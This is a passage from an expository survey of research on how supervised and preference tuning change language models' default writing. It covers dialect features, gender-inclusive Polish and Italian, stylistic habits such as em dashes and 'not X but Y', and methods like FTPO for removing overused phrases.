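Ferreira and colleagues take the contrast with Gervásio as a sign that pretraining data is critical. That is plausible, but the two models also had different starting points and tuning examples. AMALIA's strong default is also a drawback when the model is asked for Brazilian Portuguese. It scored 34.8 on those requests, closer to the European end than any other model in the test.

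Tuning played a larger role in experiments on English. In *DiaLLM*, Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026) first pretrained three models further on about 20 million tokens from 18 varieties of English. They then tuned separate copies towards Australian, Indian and Northern British English, using about 11,800 to 18,400 examples for each. A rule-based program had rewritten the answers in these examples to include features of the variety, such as "me" for "my" in Northern British English.

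Such dialect features were almost absent from the models' writing after the extra pretraining and appeared only after tuning on the rewritten answers. Later preference training mostly redistributed them. Painter and colleagues asked two people familiar with each variety to compare answers to 25 casual questions from a Llama 3.1 8B model tuned this way and from an ordinary instruction-tuned one. Excluding ties, they judged the dialect-tuned answers more dialectal in 87% of comparisons for Northern British English, 84% for Indian English and 48% for Australian English.

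The 84% result for Indian English is less reliable than it looks, because the two judges agreed on only 28% of the pairs. A model can also sound more dialectal without sounding natural. One tuned model wrote "I am understanding that being late can be frustrating", and Painter and colleagues warn that the rewriting program may produce stereotyped or overgeneralised patterns.

Even so, the experiments show that supervised tuning can get a model to use forms it almost never wrote before, even when extra pretraining has not. The rewriting program may have helped by adding dialect features throughout the training answers. By contrast, a general set of European Portuguese answers might contain many sentences that a Brazilian would write the same way, and the model can't learn from those which variety to use.

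## Can tuning make a minority form the default? Evidence from gender-inclusive language

Tuning increased the use of gender-inclusive forms in Wróblewska and Żuk's study of Polish, at least in tasks that called for them. After training on 23,532 proofreading examples, the best model supplied 65% of the words that annotators had added to make texts inclusive. With a detailed prompt instead of training, the same model supplied 15%. The study did not cover ordinary conversation, so it does not show whether the inclusive forms became the model's default.

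### The masculine generic in Polish

Polish has many pairs of nouns for people, such as "prawnik" for a male lawyer and "prawniczka" for a female one. By convention, the masculine form also covers mixed groups, people of unknown gender and sometimes individual women, a use linguists call the masculine generic. Adjectives and verbs agree with the noun, so replacing one noun can mean changing several other words. In these examples from the study, "m." marks masculine forms and "f." feminine ones.

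| Polish | Word by word |
|---|---|
| Pacjenci pozytywnie ocenili Eye Clinic. | patients (m.) positively rated (m.) Eye Clinic |
| Pacjenci i pacjentki pozytywnie ocenili/oceniły Eye Clinic. | patients (m.) and patients (f.) positively rated (m.)/rated (f.) Eye Clinic |
| Pacjentki pozytywnie oceniły Medifem. | patients (f.) positively rated (f.) Medifem |

The first sentence uses the masculine generic, and the second is its gender-inclusive version. The third needs only feminine forms because Medifem is a women's clinic, which the reader must already know.

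A model that follows the norm also has to leave many masculine nouns unchanged. Some refer to men in context, and others, such as "wujek" (uncle), always do. "Rodzic" (parent) is grammatically masculine but applies to either parent, and "komitet" (committee) doesn't refer to a person. A word list can't separate these cases reliably. *Less than one percent* (Müller-Spitzer, 2024) points out that a German masculine noun looks the same whether it refers to men or to everyone, and the same is true in Polish.

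Speakers and institutions disagree about whether the masculine generic needs replacing. The Council of Europe encourages its member states to eliminate sexist language, and the European Parliament has guidelines for gender-neutral wording. Supporters of such changes cite experiments in which French and German readers took masculine plurals to mean men, even for occupations associated with women. Critics reply that this tendency is far from proven and depends on many factors (for example, in the Worldcrunch opinion piece *A Cold German Takedown of Gender Inclusive Language*).

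A German fill-in-the-blank experiment in *Welche Geschlechtsvorstellungen erzeugen nicht-referenzielle (generische) Maskulina?* found that people sometimes read masculine generics as including women. They did so more often for plurals and for roles stereotypically associated with women than for words such as "Programmierer" (programmer). In *Geschlechtsübergreifende Maskulina im Sprachgebrauch*, Müller-Spitzer, Ochs and colleagues (2025) note that psycholinguistic studies show people associate the form more readily with men, but that few studies examine how writers use it.

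People who want a change also disagree about what to use instead. According to Wróblewska and Żuk, Polish speakers generally accept feminine nouns and paired forms more readily than neutral phrases such as "osoba studencka" (student person). The two researchers left out non-binary forms because these are not yet standardised, and they did not ask readers how inclusive the rewritten texts seemed. Their results therefore concern one version of a disputed norm.

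### What the training examples contain

Six trained linguists, all native speakers, annotated 29,763 texts from legal and administrative documents, a national corpus of Polish and parliamentary transcripts. They changed about 45% of the texts but only 2% of the tokens. Parliamentary transcripts needed changes most often (65%), and legal and administrative texts least often (26%).

The 23,532 training examples contain about 25,000 changed expressions, roughly one each. A text that needs changes often needs several, so many of the examples probably need none. These examples show the model when to leave a text alone, much as the near misses did in the experiments by Stephan and colleagues.

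Annotators could choose among several notations. Across the dataset, about 38% of the changes join the two nouns with "and", 15% use a slash, and 25% use an abbreviation with an asterisk, such as "pracowni\*ków/czek" for "employees". The remaining 22% are feminine nouns or neutral expressions such as "kadra" (staff). The guidelines advised annotators against using the asterisk in transcripts of speech and suggested writing a pair in full at first mention and abbreviating it later.

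The examples are therefore consistent in which nouns they change, but they use different notations for the inclusive forms. The earlier calculation for mixed training data implies that a model should learn to reproduce this mixture, adjusting it where the genre indicates which notation to use. A developer who wanted a single notation would have to standardise the examples first.

Wróblewska and Żuk trained seven models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, three multilingual and four specialised in Polish. All seven were already chat models, so "untuned" below means without this additional Polish training. They used LoRA at rank 128, which trains 16 times as many parameters as the earlier example at rank 8.

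The training loss also counted the tokens of the request, which in proofreading includes the original text with its masculine generics. The model may learn to use some of these forms in its own writing, as with "color" in users' requests. Wróblewska and Żuk did not compare this loss with the usual one, which counts only the answer's tokens.

### How the scoring works

Take the sentence "Tegoroczni laureaci Oscarów pozowali na czerwonym dywanie" ("This year's Oscar winners posed on the red carpet"). An inclusive version with paired forms adds three feminine words: "tegoroczne" (this year's), "laureatki" (winners) and "pozowały" (posed). A writer can arrange the pairs in many ways, so the scoring program first expands every abbreviation into full words. It then ignores word order, punctuation and conjunctions, and compares the lists of words:

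precision = correct new words / all new words the model wrote

recall = correct new words / all new words in the reference

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A model that adds "tegoroczne" and "laureatki" but does not change the verb has a precision of 100%, a recall of 67% and an F1 of 80%. If it also replaces "czerwonym dywanie" (red carpet) with two other words, precision drops to 50% and F1 to 57%. The score penalises any change the annotators did not make, whether or not it concerns gender. Where two annotators produced different valid versions, the program compares the model's answer with the closer one.

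### Proofreading results

The best results came from Bielik-11B, a Polish model with 11 billion parameters. The last column gives BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference text.

| Bielik-11B | Precision | Recall | F1 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.52 | 39.12 |
| Untuned, few-shot examples | 1.20 | 5.10 | 1.94 | 52.91 |
| Untuned, English system prompt | 1.73 | 15.34 | 3.11 | 55.79 |
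| Tuned | 72.68 | 65.09 | 68.68 | 95.22 |
| Tuned, English system prompt | 58.67 | 59.24 | 58.95 | 94.82 |
| Tuned, Polish system prompt | 32.09 | 57.58 | 41.22 | 91.82 |

The rise in F1 from 3.11 to 68.68 exaggerates how much the model learned about inclusive language. With a precision of 1.73%, the untuned model wrote about 57 other new words for every correct one, so it must have been rewriting the text or adding material. Its BLEU score was also much lower than it would have been for copying the original text, since the annotators changed so few words. The model made these extra changes even though the system prompt explained the norm in detail and forbade paraphrasing.

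Tuning therefore taught the model to add inclusive forms and to leave the rest of the text alone. Recall is a better measure of the first than F1, because unwanted extra words don't lower it. It rose from 15.34% to 65.09%, roughly a fourfold increase, compared with a 22-fold increase in F1. Even recall may understate what the untuned model could do, because the scoring program would count the annotators' feminine words as missing even if the model rephrased a sentence so that no gendered noun remained.

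Tuning helped all seven models. Without a system prompt, their F1 scores after training ranged from 48.64 to 68.68, whereas no untuned model reached 4 with any prompt. Models with extra training on Polish did better than related multilingual models. Bielik-7B scored 60.58 against 48.64 for Mistral-7B, and PLLuM-12B scored 66.79 against 60.23 for Mistral-Nemo. Most of the extra Polish text used masculine generics, which should have strengthened the competing form, but a better command of Polish endings and agreement may have mattered more. The related models also differ in their later training, so the comparison can't show whether it did.

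### Why the tuned model misses a third of the changes

Wróblewska and Żuk suggest that the tuned models make a change only when they are very confident, which keeps precision high but lowers recall. Six of the seven models fit this pattern when trained without a system prompt. The exception is Mistral-7B, with a precision of 43.78% and a recall of 54.70%.

The training data may encourage this caution. In the proofreading examples, copying the next word of the original is almost always correct. Suppose a model gives a 40% probability to starting an inclusive form and 60% to copying the masculine noun. If it always picks the most probable token, it will miss every such case. One miss can also leave several words masculine, because adjectives and verbs agree with the noun.

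The scoring method also lowers the score. If both annotators wrote "personel medyczny" (medical staff) and the model wrote a pair of nouns for doctors, the program would count the pair as wrong and the annotators' words as missing. The rate of acceptable choices is therefore probably somewhat higher than 65%.

Even so, few readers would find the result consistent. Texts that needed changes had about three changed tokens on average. If the model supplied each of three words independently with a probability of 65%, it would supply all three in about 27% of such texts. The real share may be higher, because words that agree grammatically tend to change together, so misses probably cluster.

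A system prompt made the tuned models worse. Wróblewska and Żuk trained versions of seven models with a Polish system prompt, an English one, or none, and the version with none had the highest F1 for every model. They suggest that tuning had already taught the norm and made the prompt redundant, but redundancy doesn't explain why the Polish prompt cut Bielik-11B's F1 by 27 points. Most of that loss was in precision, so the prompt seems to have led to more unwanted changes, possibly because its long rules about genre and notation suggested changes that the annotators had not made.

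### Translation is harder

The study also tested translation between English and gender-inclusive Polish. Translating into English is easier, because "pacjenci i pacjentki" becomes "patients". When translating into Polish, the model must decide, often from very little context, whether "patients" needs both forms or only one.

The first experiment used 1,728 human-written training pairs from European legal texts. Tuning raised Bielik-11B's BLEU score for translation into English from 47.60 to 55.19. It lowered the score for translation into Polish from 41.49 to 34.26, while few-shot examples with an English system prompt raised it to 43.02. Wróblewska and Żuk attribute the drop to the small size and narrow range of the training set.

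They then created a larger set of about 23,500 pairs by adding machine translations of the proofreading texts. On a test set built the same way, the model trained on the larger set scored 46.57 for translation into Polish, compared with 21.23 for the model trained on the small one. On the human-written test set, however, the BLEU score barely changed, from 34.26 to 34.29. The chrF score, which compares sequences of characters, rose from 55.08 to 63.93 but stayed below the untuned model's 71.78.

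More data clearly improved results on texts similar to those added. The results do not support the paper's broader conclusion that the model learned inclusive language without any loss of translation quality. A valid inclusive wording can get a low BLEU score because it differs from the reference, but a human evaluator also found invented passages, omissions and repetitions in translations by a tuned Bielik-11B. In the half of the translations with the lowest BLEU scores, the average rating was 1.3 out of 5 for completeness and 3.6 for gender inclusivity, so the model often used inclusive forms even when it translated badly.

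General knowledge declined much less. On a Polish test with 18,800 questions from 154 fields, Bielik-11B's accuracy fell from 56.56% to 55.74% after the proofreading training and to 55.87% after the translation training.

### Has the default changed?

The proofreading scores do not measure the model's default style, because the request already hints at gender-inclusive language. The example in the appendix asks the model to revise a text so that it contains no "harmful or exclusionary content". An untuned model could take that as a request to remove insults, but the tuned model has learned from thousands of such requests that it means using gender-inclusive language. This training makes the model better at following the request, but it may not change how the model writes when answering an unrelated question, such as one about gardening.

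Translation into Polish comes closer to a test of the default, partly because the model had no Polish original whose masculine forms it could copy. A sample request for translation into English does not mention gender. If the requests for Polish did not either, the model had to use inclusive forms without being told to.

In 114 translations, the human evaluator found 512 words that needed an inclusive form. The tuned Bielik-11B attempted an inclusive form in 68% of cases, and the form was correct in 55%. The errors included malformed abbreviations, such as "szefo\*wie/wowe" instead of "szefo\*wie/we" for "bosses". The model had apparently learned to use an asterisk and a slash, but not always which endings to put around them.

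This is evidence of a habit, though a narrow one. The test texts came from the same few European treaties and charters as the human-written training texts, so the model may have learned to use inclusive forms mainly in legal prose. Wróblewska and Żuk also give no comparable count for the untuned model, so readers cannot tell how much of the 68% came from tuning.

A test of the default would use ordinary questions in Polish, such as how a school should prepare for a trip, and count which forms the model uses for teachers and pupils. Doyen and Todirascu (2025), in *Man Made Language Models?*, did this in French with six chat models that had no special training in inclusive language, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku. After removing questions about specific people, they used 10,000 questions without masculine generics and 4,556 with them.

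On average, 27.57% of the answers to the first set contained a masculine generic, compared with 78.55% for the second. The first figure is low mainly because many answers do not mention people. Among the answers that do, about 69 to 76% contained a masculine generic. The user's wording still matters, since masculine generics made up 54 to 59% of the nouns for people in answers to the first set and 77 to 80% in answers to the second. A Polish model that uses inclusive forms after a neutral question might therefore return to masculine forms when the user uses them.

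The models wrote fewer than one inclusive form, such as "il ou elle" (he or she), for every 100 nouns for people in the first set. Neutral nouns were more common, at 15 to 18%, mostly because the models used "personne" (person). People wrote much the same way. In two collections of human answers, masculine generics made up 61% and 65% of the nouns for people. A French developer would therefore be training against both the models' defaults and common usage.

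The same test could compare a model before and after tuning. In *Tackling the Generic Masculine*, Schmidt and Hess examined German answers in a similar way and found that a strict system prompt greatly increased neutral and mixed forms. Like the Polish proofreading scores, that result measures how well a model follows instructions.

### Learning a word and learning when to use it

A model can learn to write a new form without learning where to use it. It may then fail to use the form where the norm applies (under-application) or use it where the norm does not apply (over-application). In English, one model clearly shows both errors.

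Bartl and Leavy (2024), in *From Showgirls to Performers*, compiled 692 pairs of gendered and neutral English terms, such as "chairman" and "chairperson". They used these to rewrite a small corpus of news, web pages and encyclopedia articles, about 514,000 tokens long. In one version, a program also replaced "he" and "she" with singular "they". Bartl and Leavy then continued training three small models on the rewritten text. They used plain text without requests and answers, but this raised the probability of the new words in the same way as instruction tuning.

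The main goal was to reduce stereotyping, and the results were mixed. On a test of whether models prefer stereotyped sentences, where 50% means no preference, RoBERTa's score fell from 60.15% to 49.04%, and the other two models' scores also moved closer to 50%. On another test, stereotyping increased in PHI-1.5. Neither test measures how often a model uses neutral words.

In a follow-up, *Adapting Psycholinguistic Research for LLMs*, Bartl, Murphy and Leavy (2025) came closer to addressing that question. They gave models a sentence such as "The sportswoman was waiting on the steps" and measured the probability of "he", "she" and "they" in the next sentence. They repeated this with "sportsman", "athlete" and many other nouns. In the plural version, the choices were "men", "women" and "people".

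Models without the special training rarely treated "they" as singular. In Qwen2.5, the largest model tested, "they" was only about 12% as probable as "he" after a neutral noun such as "athlete". In the version of GPT-2 trained on the rewritten corpus, "they" was much more probable than "he" or "she", even after "sportswoman". But after a neutral plural noun such as "athletes", the most probable continuation was still "men".

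The training text explains the first result. The program replaced pronouns regardless of context, so a sentence about a particular man also received "they". No example had "she" as the right choice, so the loss was lowest for a model that ignored the gender of the noun. The second result probably has to do with the words the corpus covered. Most of the term pairs were compounds such as "newsmen" and "reporters", so the model got little training in choosing between "men" and "people".

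Bartl and colleagues suggest replacing fewer pronouns. It would also help to keep "she" for someone already identified as a woman and use "they" where the text leaves the gender open. The Polish annotators made this kind of distinction, and it seems to have worked. In the 114 translations, the evaluator found only two cases where the tuned model added gender marking to words that did not refer to people. In one, it translated the "no" in "no Member State" as "żadn\*emu/ej", which has both masculine and feminine endings.

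In the German part of the follow-up, Bartl and colleagues tested whether inclusive forms change the probability a model gives to "Männer" (men), "Frauen" (women) and "Personen" (persons) in the next sentence. They tried eight ways of writing nouns such as "veterinarians", including the feminine plural and forms with an asterisk. "Männer" was always the most probable of the three words, but the inclusive forms raised the probability of the other two. When the model continued the text freely, it mostly used the form in the prompt, often by repeating the whole phrase. A test prompt that already contains an inclusive form may therefore measure little more than copying.

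### How the training data shifts the balance

Experiments in Italian show that the choice of examples can push a model towards either error. In *Gender-Neutral Rewriting in Italian*, Piergentili, Savoldi and colleagues (2025) asked models to remove unnecessary gender marking from a sentence without changing its meaning. In Italian, this often requires rewording the whole sentence. For example, "Tutti i senatori sono stati informati" (All the senators have been informed) can become "Ogni membro del Senato ha ricevuto l'informazione" (Every member of the Senate has received the information).

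The researchers used LoRA to train six models on 162,778 pairs of gendered and neutral sentences, most of them generated by a language model. Many pairs differed in more than gender. Models trained on the full set neutralised more sentences, and four of the six beat Llama 3.3 70B, the best of the openly available models that the researchers had prompted with examples. But they also added unrelated content, much as their training pairs did.

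The researchers then kept only the half of the pairs with the most similar meaning, according to an automatic score with a maximum of 1. Models trained on this half preserved the meaning but left more gendered words in place, and two of them neutralised fewer sentences than they had before any training. Piergentili and colleagues conclude that the filter favoured similarity too strongly. Professional neutral rewrites averaged 0.933 on the same score, below the filter's cutoff of 0.944, so it would have rejected a typical human rewrite and kept pairs that needed only small changes.

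Prompting worked much better here than in Polish. With eight examples in the prompt, GPT-4.1 neutralised up to 89% of the sentences and generally kept the meaning. GPT-4.1 is stronger than Bielik-11B, and the scoring was more lenient, since a judge model accepted any neutral wording. The near-zero scores of the untuned Polish models therefore don't prove that prompts can't produce inclusive language.

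Weaker models can often recognise when a gender-neutral translation is appropriate but cannot produce one consistently. *Mind the Inclusivity Gap* (Savoldi, Negri and colleagues, 2025) found this in translation from English into Spanish, German, Italian and Greek. This is the reverse of GPT-2's problem with "they", so the tuning examples should show more ways to phrase a neutral sentence rather than give more practice in deciding when to write one.

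A model may also overuse one solution. In *Challenging the Abilities of Large Language Models in Italian* (2025), annotators found that 40% of the outputs they examined on two test sets were fully neutral and 38% were still fully gendered. When larger models produced inclusive text, they often repeated the same device, such as adding "persona" (person). This satisfies the norm but may soon sound mechanical.

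A developer can detect these problems by testing matched requests and scoring each kind of error separately. In Polish, one request might be about patients at a general clinic, another about patients at a women's clinic, and a third about a named male patient. A model that writes "pacjenci i pacjentki" ("male and female patients") in all three answers has learned the phrase but not when to use it, yet it would get the highest score if the developer only counted inclusive forms.

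## Can further tuning remove writing habits that earlier tuning strengthened?

Further tuning can remove writing habits a model picked up in earlier post-training, at least in the kinds of text researchers have tested. In one experiment, supervised tuning cut a common figure of speech from 75.4 to 1.7 uses per 10,000 words. Few of the experiments tested whether other habits replaced the ones removed.

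### How tuned models depart from human writing

Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, split each of 12,000 English texts, from podcast transcripts to academic papers, into two chunks of about 500 words. They gave six models the first chunk, asked for 500 more words in the same style, tone and diction, and compared the result with the second chunk. They dropped the texts for which a model refused or wrote something unusable, which left 8,290.

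They counted 66 features that the linguist Douglas Biber uses to describe kinds of writing. The table shows some of the features that set GPT-4o apart, with invented examples.

| Feature | Example | GPT-4o's rate relative to people |
|---|---|---|
| Present participial clause | "The sun sinks, turning the clouds pink." | 5.3 times |
| "That" clause as subject | "That the sky turns red surprises nobody." | 2.6 times |
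| Noun made from a verb or adjective | "The brightness depends on the movement of the air." | 2.1 times |
| Two words or phrases of one kind joined together | "a red and orange sky" | 1.9 times |
| Passive that names no agent | "The blue light is scattered." | about half |

The two Llama 3 base models used such features at close to human rates, while their tuned versions departed from those rates in much the same direction as GPT-4o. A simple classifier typically distinguished a tuned model's text from human text with 93% to 98% accuracy, compared with only about 75% for the base models. Larger models did not write more like people than smaller ones did.

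Vocabulary showed the same split. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as people did. It used "tapestry" 155 times as often, and the word appeared in 23% of its texts. Neither word would stand out in a novel, but GPT-4o used both in every genre.

The request asked for the style of the original, so these figures do not measure default style as defined here. The tuned models kept their habits despite that instruction, so without it they might have differed from people even more. Reinhart and colleagues attribute the habits to instruction tuning, but they compared base models with finished chat models, so preference training may also have contributed.

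A second study used a similar design and reached a similar result for English. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, tested 16 models on contemporary British English and on Czech. They combined features that tend to occur together into broader dimensions. For example, past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns are both common in fiction and rare in contracts, so both count towards a narrative dimension. The benchmark score on each dimension is

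b = (average of v_human − v_model) / SE

where v is a text's position on the dimension. SE is the standard error of the difference between the first and second parts of the human texts, which allows for the fact that people also drift in style as they write.

In English, the 405-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1 came closest to the human texts. Overall, it was about as far from them as two parts of the same human text are from each other. Most models failed on the dimension that measures how much a text relies on the reader knowing the situation, but davinci-002, an older OpenAI base model, did very well on it. The tuned models usually shifted towards denser, more informational prose and more explicit references.

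Base models did not have the same advantage in Czech, where most of them could not produce coherent text. All the models were further from human writing in Czech than in English, but the size of that gap is uncertain because the measure depends on a standard error, which shrinks as the number of texts grows, and the two collections differ in size. The tuned models also needed an instruction to continue the text and the base models did not, so some of the difference between them in English may come from the prompts.

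### Which stage adds the habits

*Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) tests how far a method called PASTA can lower the detection rate of Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, after each stage of post-training in two families of open models, OLMo and Tülu. In the Tülu family, PASTA lowered the rate after supervised tuning by 51.0 points for college essays, 56.0 for fiction and 59.1 for scientific abstracts.

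Supervised tuning generally left the strongest removable stylistic signature, but later stages added to it in some genres. For scientific abstracts by OLMo, PASTA reduced Pangram detection by 9.4 points after supervised tuning and by 22.0 after direct preference optimisation. The measure is indirect, since it captures only the part of a model's style that PASTA can remove and Pangram can detect.

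The overused "not X but Y" construction may have a different origin. *Not X, but When* (2026) counts its Mandarin equivalent in answers to 1,061 prompts. People used it 0.942 times per 10,000 characters, and the commercial models in the study used it between 2.38 and 8.68 times. But ten of twelve open models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters used it fewer than 0.5 times. Some of the twelve were base models, and others had been through supervised tuning or DPO, so these methods do not automatically produce the habit. The commercial models may have learned it from particular training data or from a kind of preference training that the open models did not have, and they are probably also much larger.

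### The em dash

The em dash, the long dash that sets off part of a sentence, became the best-known sign of AI writing. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) asked twelve chat models for 1,000-word essays on ten everyday topics. In a second condition, Freeburg also asked the models to write flowing paragraphs without markdown, the plain-text code for headings, bullet points and bold type. The table shows em dashes per 1,000 words for seven of the models.

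| Model | Essay request only | Told to avoid markdown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.62 | 9.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.09 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 6.95 | 5.41 |
| GPT-4o | 4.12 | 2.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.53 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.43 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Eight published essays by people averaged 3.23, so only some of the models overused the em dash by that standard. But the essays ranged from 0.33 to 17.12, so a different choice of writers could have changed the average a lot.

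Freeburg then repeated the test on four models and added a third condition, an explicit ban on em dashes. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stopped using them. GPT-4.1 only reduced its use, from 11.51 without instructions to 3.86 under the ban, which is still about four per essay and above the human average. In 5,000-word essays, its rate under the ban was 6.97 per 1,000 words.

Freeburg argues that models learn from markdown to treat dashes as boundaries between units of text, and that the em dash is the only such mark they can still use in plain prose. In this account, post-training then strengthens or weakens the tendency. Across the twelve models, the rates of markdown and em dashes are moderately correlated (about 0.57, calculated from Freeburg's counts). But Claude Opus 4.6 used very little markdown and a great many em dashes, and the em dash has no function in markdown.

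The theory is also hard to refute, as Freeburg acknowledges, because it explains frequent em dashes as a tendency that post-training amplified and their absence as one that post-training suppressed. In the only direct comparison, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B wrote four em dashes in 8,186 words and the tuned version wrote none in 9,241. The base model's rate of 0.49 per 1,000 words is far below the human average, so it offers little support for the idea that pretraining gives models an unusually strong tendency to use them. Other writers have suggested that the habit comes from nineteenth-century books in the training data, or that the people who rate answers associate em dashes with educated prose.

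Freeburg worked alone and used only ten essays per model and condition, or three for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The experiment compares finished products, so it cannot separate the effects of supervised tuning from those of preference training. Freeburg uses "RLHF" as shorthand for all of post-training. The results still show that models trained on broadly similar web text can end up with very different punctuation, so developers must have considerable control over it, whether or not they use that control deliberately.

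### Training against a list of overused phrases

To remove a habit, a developer first has to identify it. Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, automated this step. They had each model write 2,000 pieces in response to creative-writing prompts from Reddit, then divided the frequency of every word and short phrase by its frequency in human writing:

ρ = frequency in the model's text / frequency in human text

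For Gemma 3 12B, the ratio was 85,513 for the name "Elara" and 1,192 for "heart hammered ribs", a phrase such as "her heart hammered against her ribs" with the common words removed. Ratios this large partly reflect how rarely people use these patterns. The lists also differ between model families and genres, so a developer who wants to remove such patterns from business letters would have to make a new list using business letters.

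The next step is a sampler that enforces a ban while the model writes. When a banned phrase appears, the program goes back to the phrase's first token, multiplies that token's probability by 10^(−10s) and picks a token again. The strength s runs from 0, which allows the phrase, to 1, which blocks it. At intermediate settings, the model can still write "tapestry" in an essay about tapestries, because no other word is nearly as probable there. The sampler removed every banned pattern without lowering writing quality, but it cut generation speed by 69% to 96%.

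Paech and colleagues therefore used the sampler's corrections as training data. Suppose the model has written "Once upon a time, Princess" and is about to add "Elara". The training example consists of the text so far, "Elara" as the rejected token, and several plausible alternatives, such as "Nadia" and "Freya". They call this form of single-token preference training final token preference optimisation (FTPO).

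For each alternative, let Δ be its logit minus the logit of the rejected token. The main part of the loss is a weighted average over the alternatives of

log(1 + e^(m − Δ))

The weight falls to zero as Δ reaches the margin m, which is 2 by default. The alternative is then about 7.4 times as probable as the rejected token (e² ≈ 7.4), and training stops pushing the two apart. If four alternatives all reach the margin, "Elara" has a probability of at most about 3%. Two further terms penalise changes to the logits, weakly for the tokens in the example and strongly for the rest of the vocabulary.

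These limits matter because the targeted words are ones the model is very likely to produce, and suppressing them takes a large change to the model. When the researchers in effect switched off the margin, the model's score for writing quality fell from 67.80 to 19.57, and it began to repeat single words.

Paech and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B, which Google had already post-trained, with both FTPO and DPO on the same single-token examples. They used other models to judge writing quality.

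| Version of Gemma 3 12B | Banned patterns removed | Writing quality | Long stories | Diversity of vocabulary | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0% | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 | 88.8% |
| FTPO, 2,000 patterns | 92.4% | 68.9 | 47.5 | 101.1 | 87.6% |
| FTPO, 8,000 patterns | 83.4% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95.1 | 88.9% |
| DPO, 2,000 patterns | 82.0% | 63.0 | 36.6 | 91.0 | 84.7% |
| DPO, 8,000 patterns | 81.4% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 73.9 | 86.4% |

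FTPO removed more of the patterns than DPO and did less damage, but the difference depends partly on the settings. With a list of 1,000 patterns and a tighter limit on how far the model could change, DPO lowered quality by less than 1% and removed 74.7% of the patterns, compared with 94.4% for FTPO. Developers normally use DPO on whole answers, so the comparison doesn't show how well DPO works in its usual form. Paech and colleagues did not test ordinary instruction tuning on cleaned-up answers.

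The method worked less well on Llama 3.3 70B, which tended to repeat itself after preference training. The researchers trained only its output layer to avoid the repetition, and this removed 66.4% of the patterns.

Single-token training suits a fixed phrase such as "voice barely above a whisper", which has a recognisable first token. It is less suited to the pattern "It's not X, it's Y", which can begin and continue in many ways. Paech and colleagues found this pattern up to 6.3 times as often in some models as in human writing, and describe such forms as difficult to unlearn. Their sampler eliminated it from the output of a small Qwen model, but they did not report trying to train it away.

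### Removing "not X but Y"

In *Artificial Epanorthosis*, Boggia (2026) used Italian text to train a model to avoid epanorthosis, the classical name for correcting oneself for effect. A chatbot might write, for example, "A sunset is not an ending. It is a promise."

Boggia first compared English texts by three sizes of Claude with human texts in the same genres. In speeches, the models used the figure 33.5 times per 10,000 words and people used it 14.9 times. In informal questions and answers, the models used it 1.3 times and people 8.2 times. The other genres showed no clear difference. Boggia tested seven genres, and neither result would be significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The human speeches also dated from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. But if the pattern is real, a developer would have to aim for a suitable rate in each genre rather than try to remove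 the figure entirely.

For the main training experiment, Boggia paired Italian passages that used the figure with plain versions of the same content. LoRA tuning on 797 of the plain versions reduced the figure in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 75.4 to 1.7 uses per 10,000 words. The test covered speeches, promotional texts and arguments, and the prompts did not mention the figure, so tuning had changed the default in those genres.

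An earlier attempt with DPO failed. The model learned to rank the plain versions above the others, but its own use of the figure of speech rose from 60.3 to 68.9. This is weak evidence against preference training in general, because the run used only 570 pairs and a smaller LoRA adapter. *Antislop* also shows that preference training can remove fixed phrases.

Supervised tuning overshot the human rate, which Boggia puts at about 12 per 10,000 words for Italian arguments and 14 for speeches. Boggia therefore tried adding only part of the LoRA change, using the weights W + αBA with α between 0 and 1.

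| α | Speeches | Promotional texts | Arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no change) | 64.5 | 68.5 | 51.3 |
| 0.25 | 33.3 | 96.0 | 38.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.0 | 32.7 | 37.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.0 | 7.7 | 12.3 |
| 1 (full change) | 0.0 | 14.1 | 0.0 |

No single value of α suits every genre. At α = 0.75, arguments contain the figure at almost exactly the human rate, but speeches no longer contain it at all. Each number comes from only 12 texts, so some of the irregularities, such as the jump to 96.0 in promotional texts, may be due to chance.

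The human rates are uncertain too. The rate for arguments comes from a single eighteenth-century author, Cesare Beccaria. Two annotators checked a version of the Italian detector and found that 82% of the cases it flagged in model-written text were genuine corrections, compared with only 17% in human text. The human rates are therefore probably too high, and a model that matches them may still overuse corrections.

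Different training data could also prevent overshooting. By the earlier calculation for mixed examples, a model trained on answers that never contain the figure has the lowest loss when it never uses the figure. If the answers kept the figure where a good writer would use it, the model could in principle learn both how often and where to use it, though Boggia did not test this.

Three remedies that need no training also worked to some extent. Telling three Claude models in one line to avoid the figure cut its use from 39.6 to 10.9 in speeches and from 56.9 to 17.2 in arguments. Choosing the best of six answers reduced its use from 59.9 to 20.9 overall, and asking a model to rewrite its draft removed the figure. Boggia also discusses cleaning up the original tuning data, adjusting the probabilities of particular words and altering the model's internal activations, but only as proposals.

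None of these tests measured whether the content stayed the same. A model that has learned not to contradict users just for rhetorical effect might also stop correcting their real mistakes, and the detector would count that as a success.

### Replacing the whole manner at once

A developer can also train on human writing, hoping to replace many habits at once without listing them. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, tuned a separate version of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They divided the books into excerpts of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o describe what happens in each one. Each training request contained the description and an instruction to write in the author's style, and the original excerpt was the answer.

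The researchers then compared the tuned models' writing with excerpts written for the same task by students and graduates of leading American creative-writing programmes. The judges were 28 of these expert writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated lay readers. None of the judges knew which excerpts were by a model. For the comparison before tuning, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote from a prompt with 20 sample excerpts and a description of the author's style.

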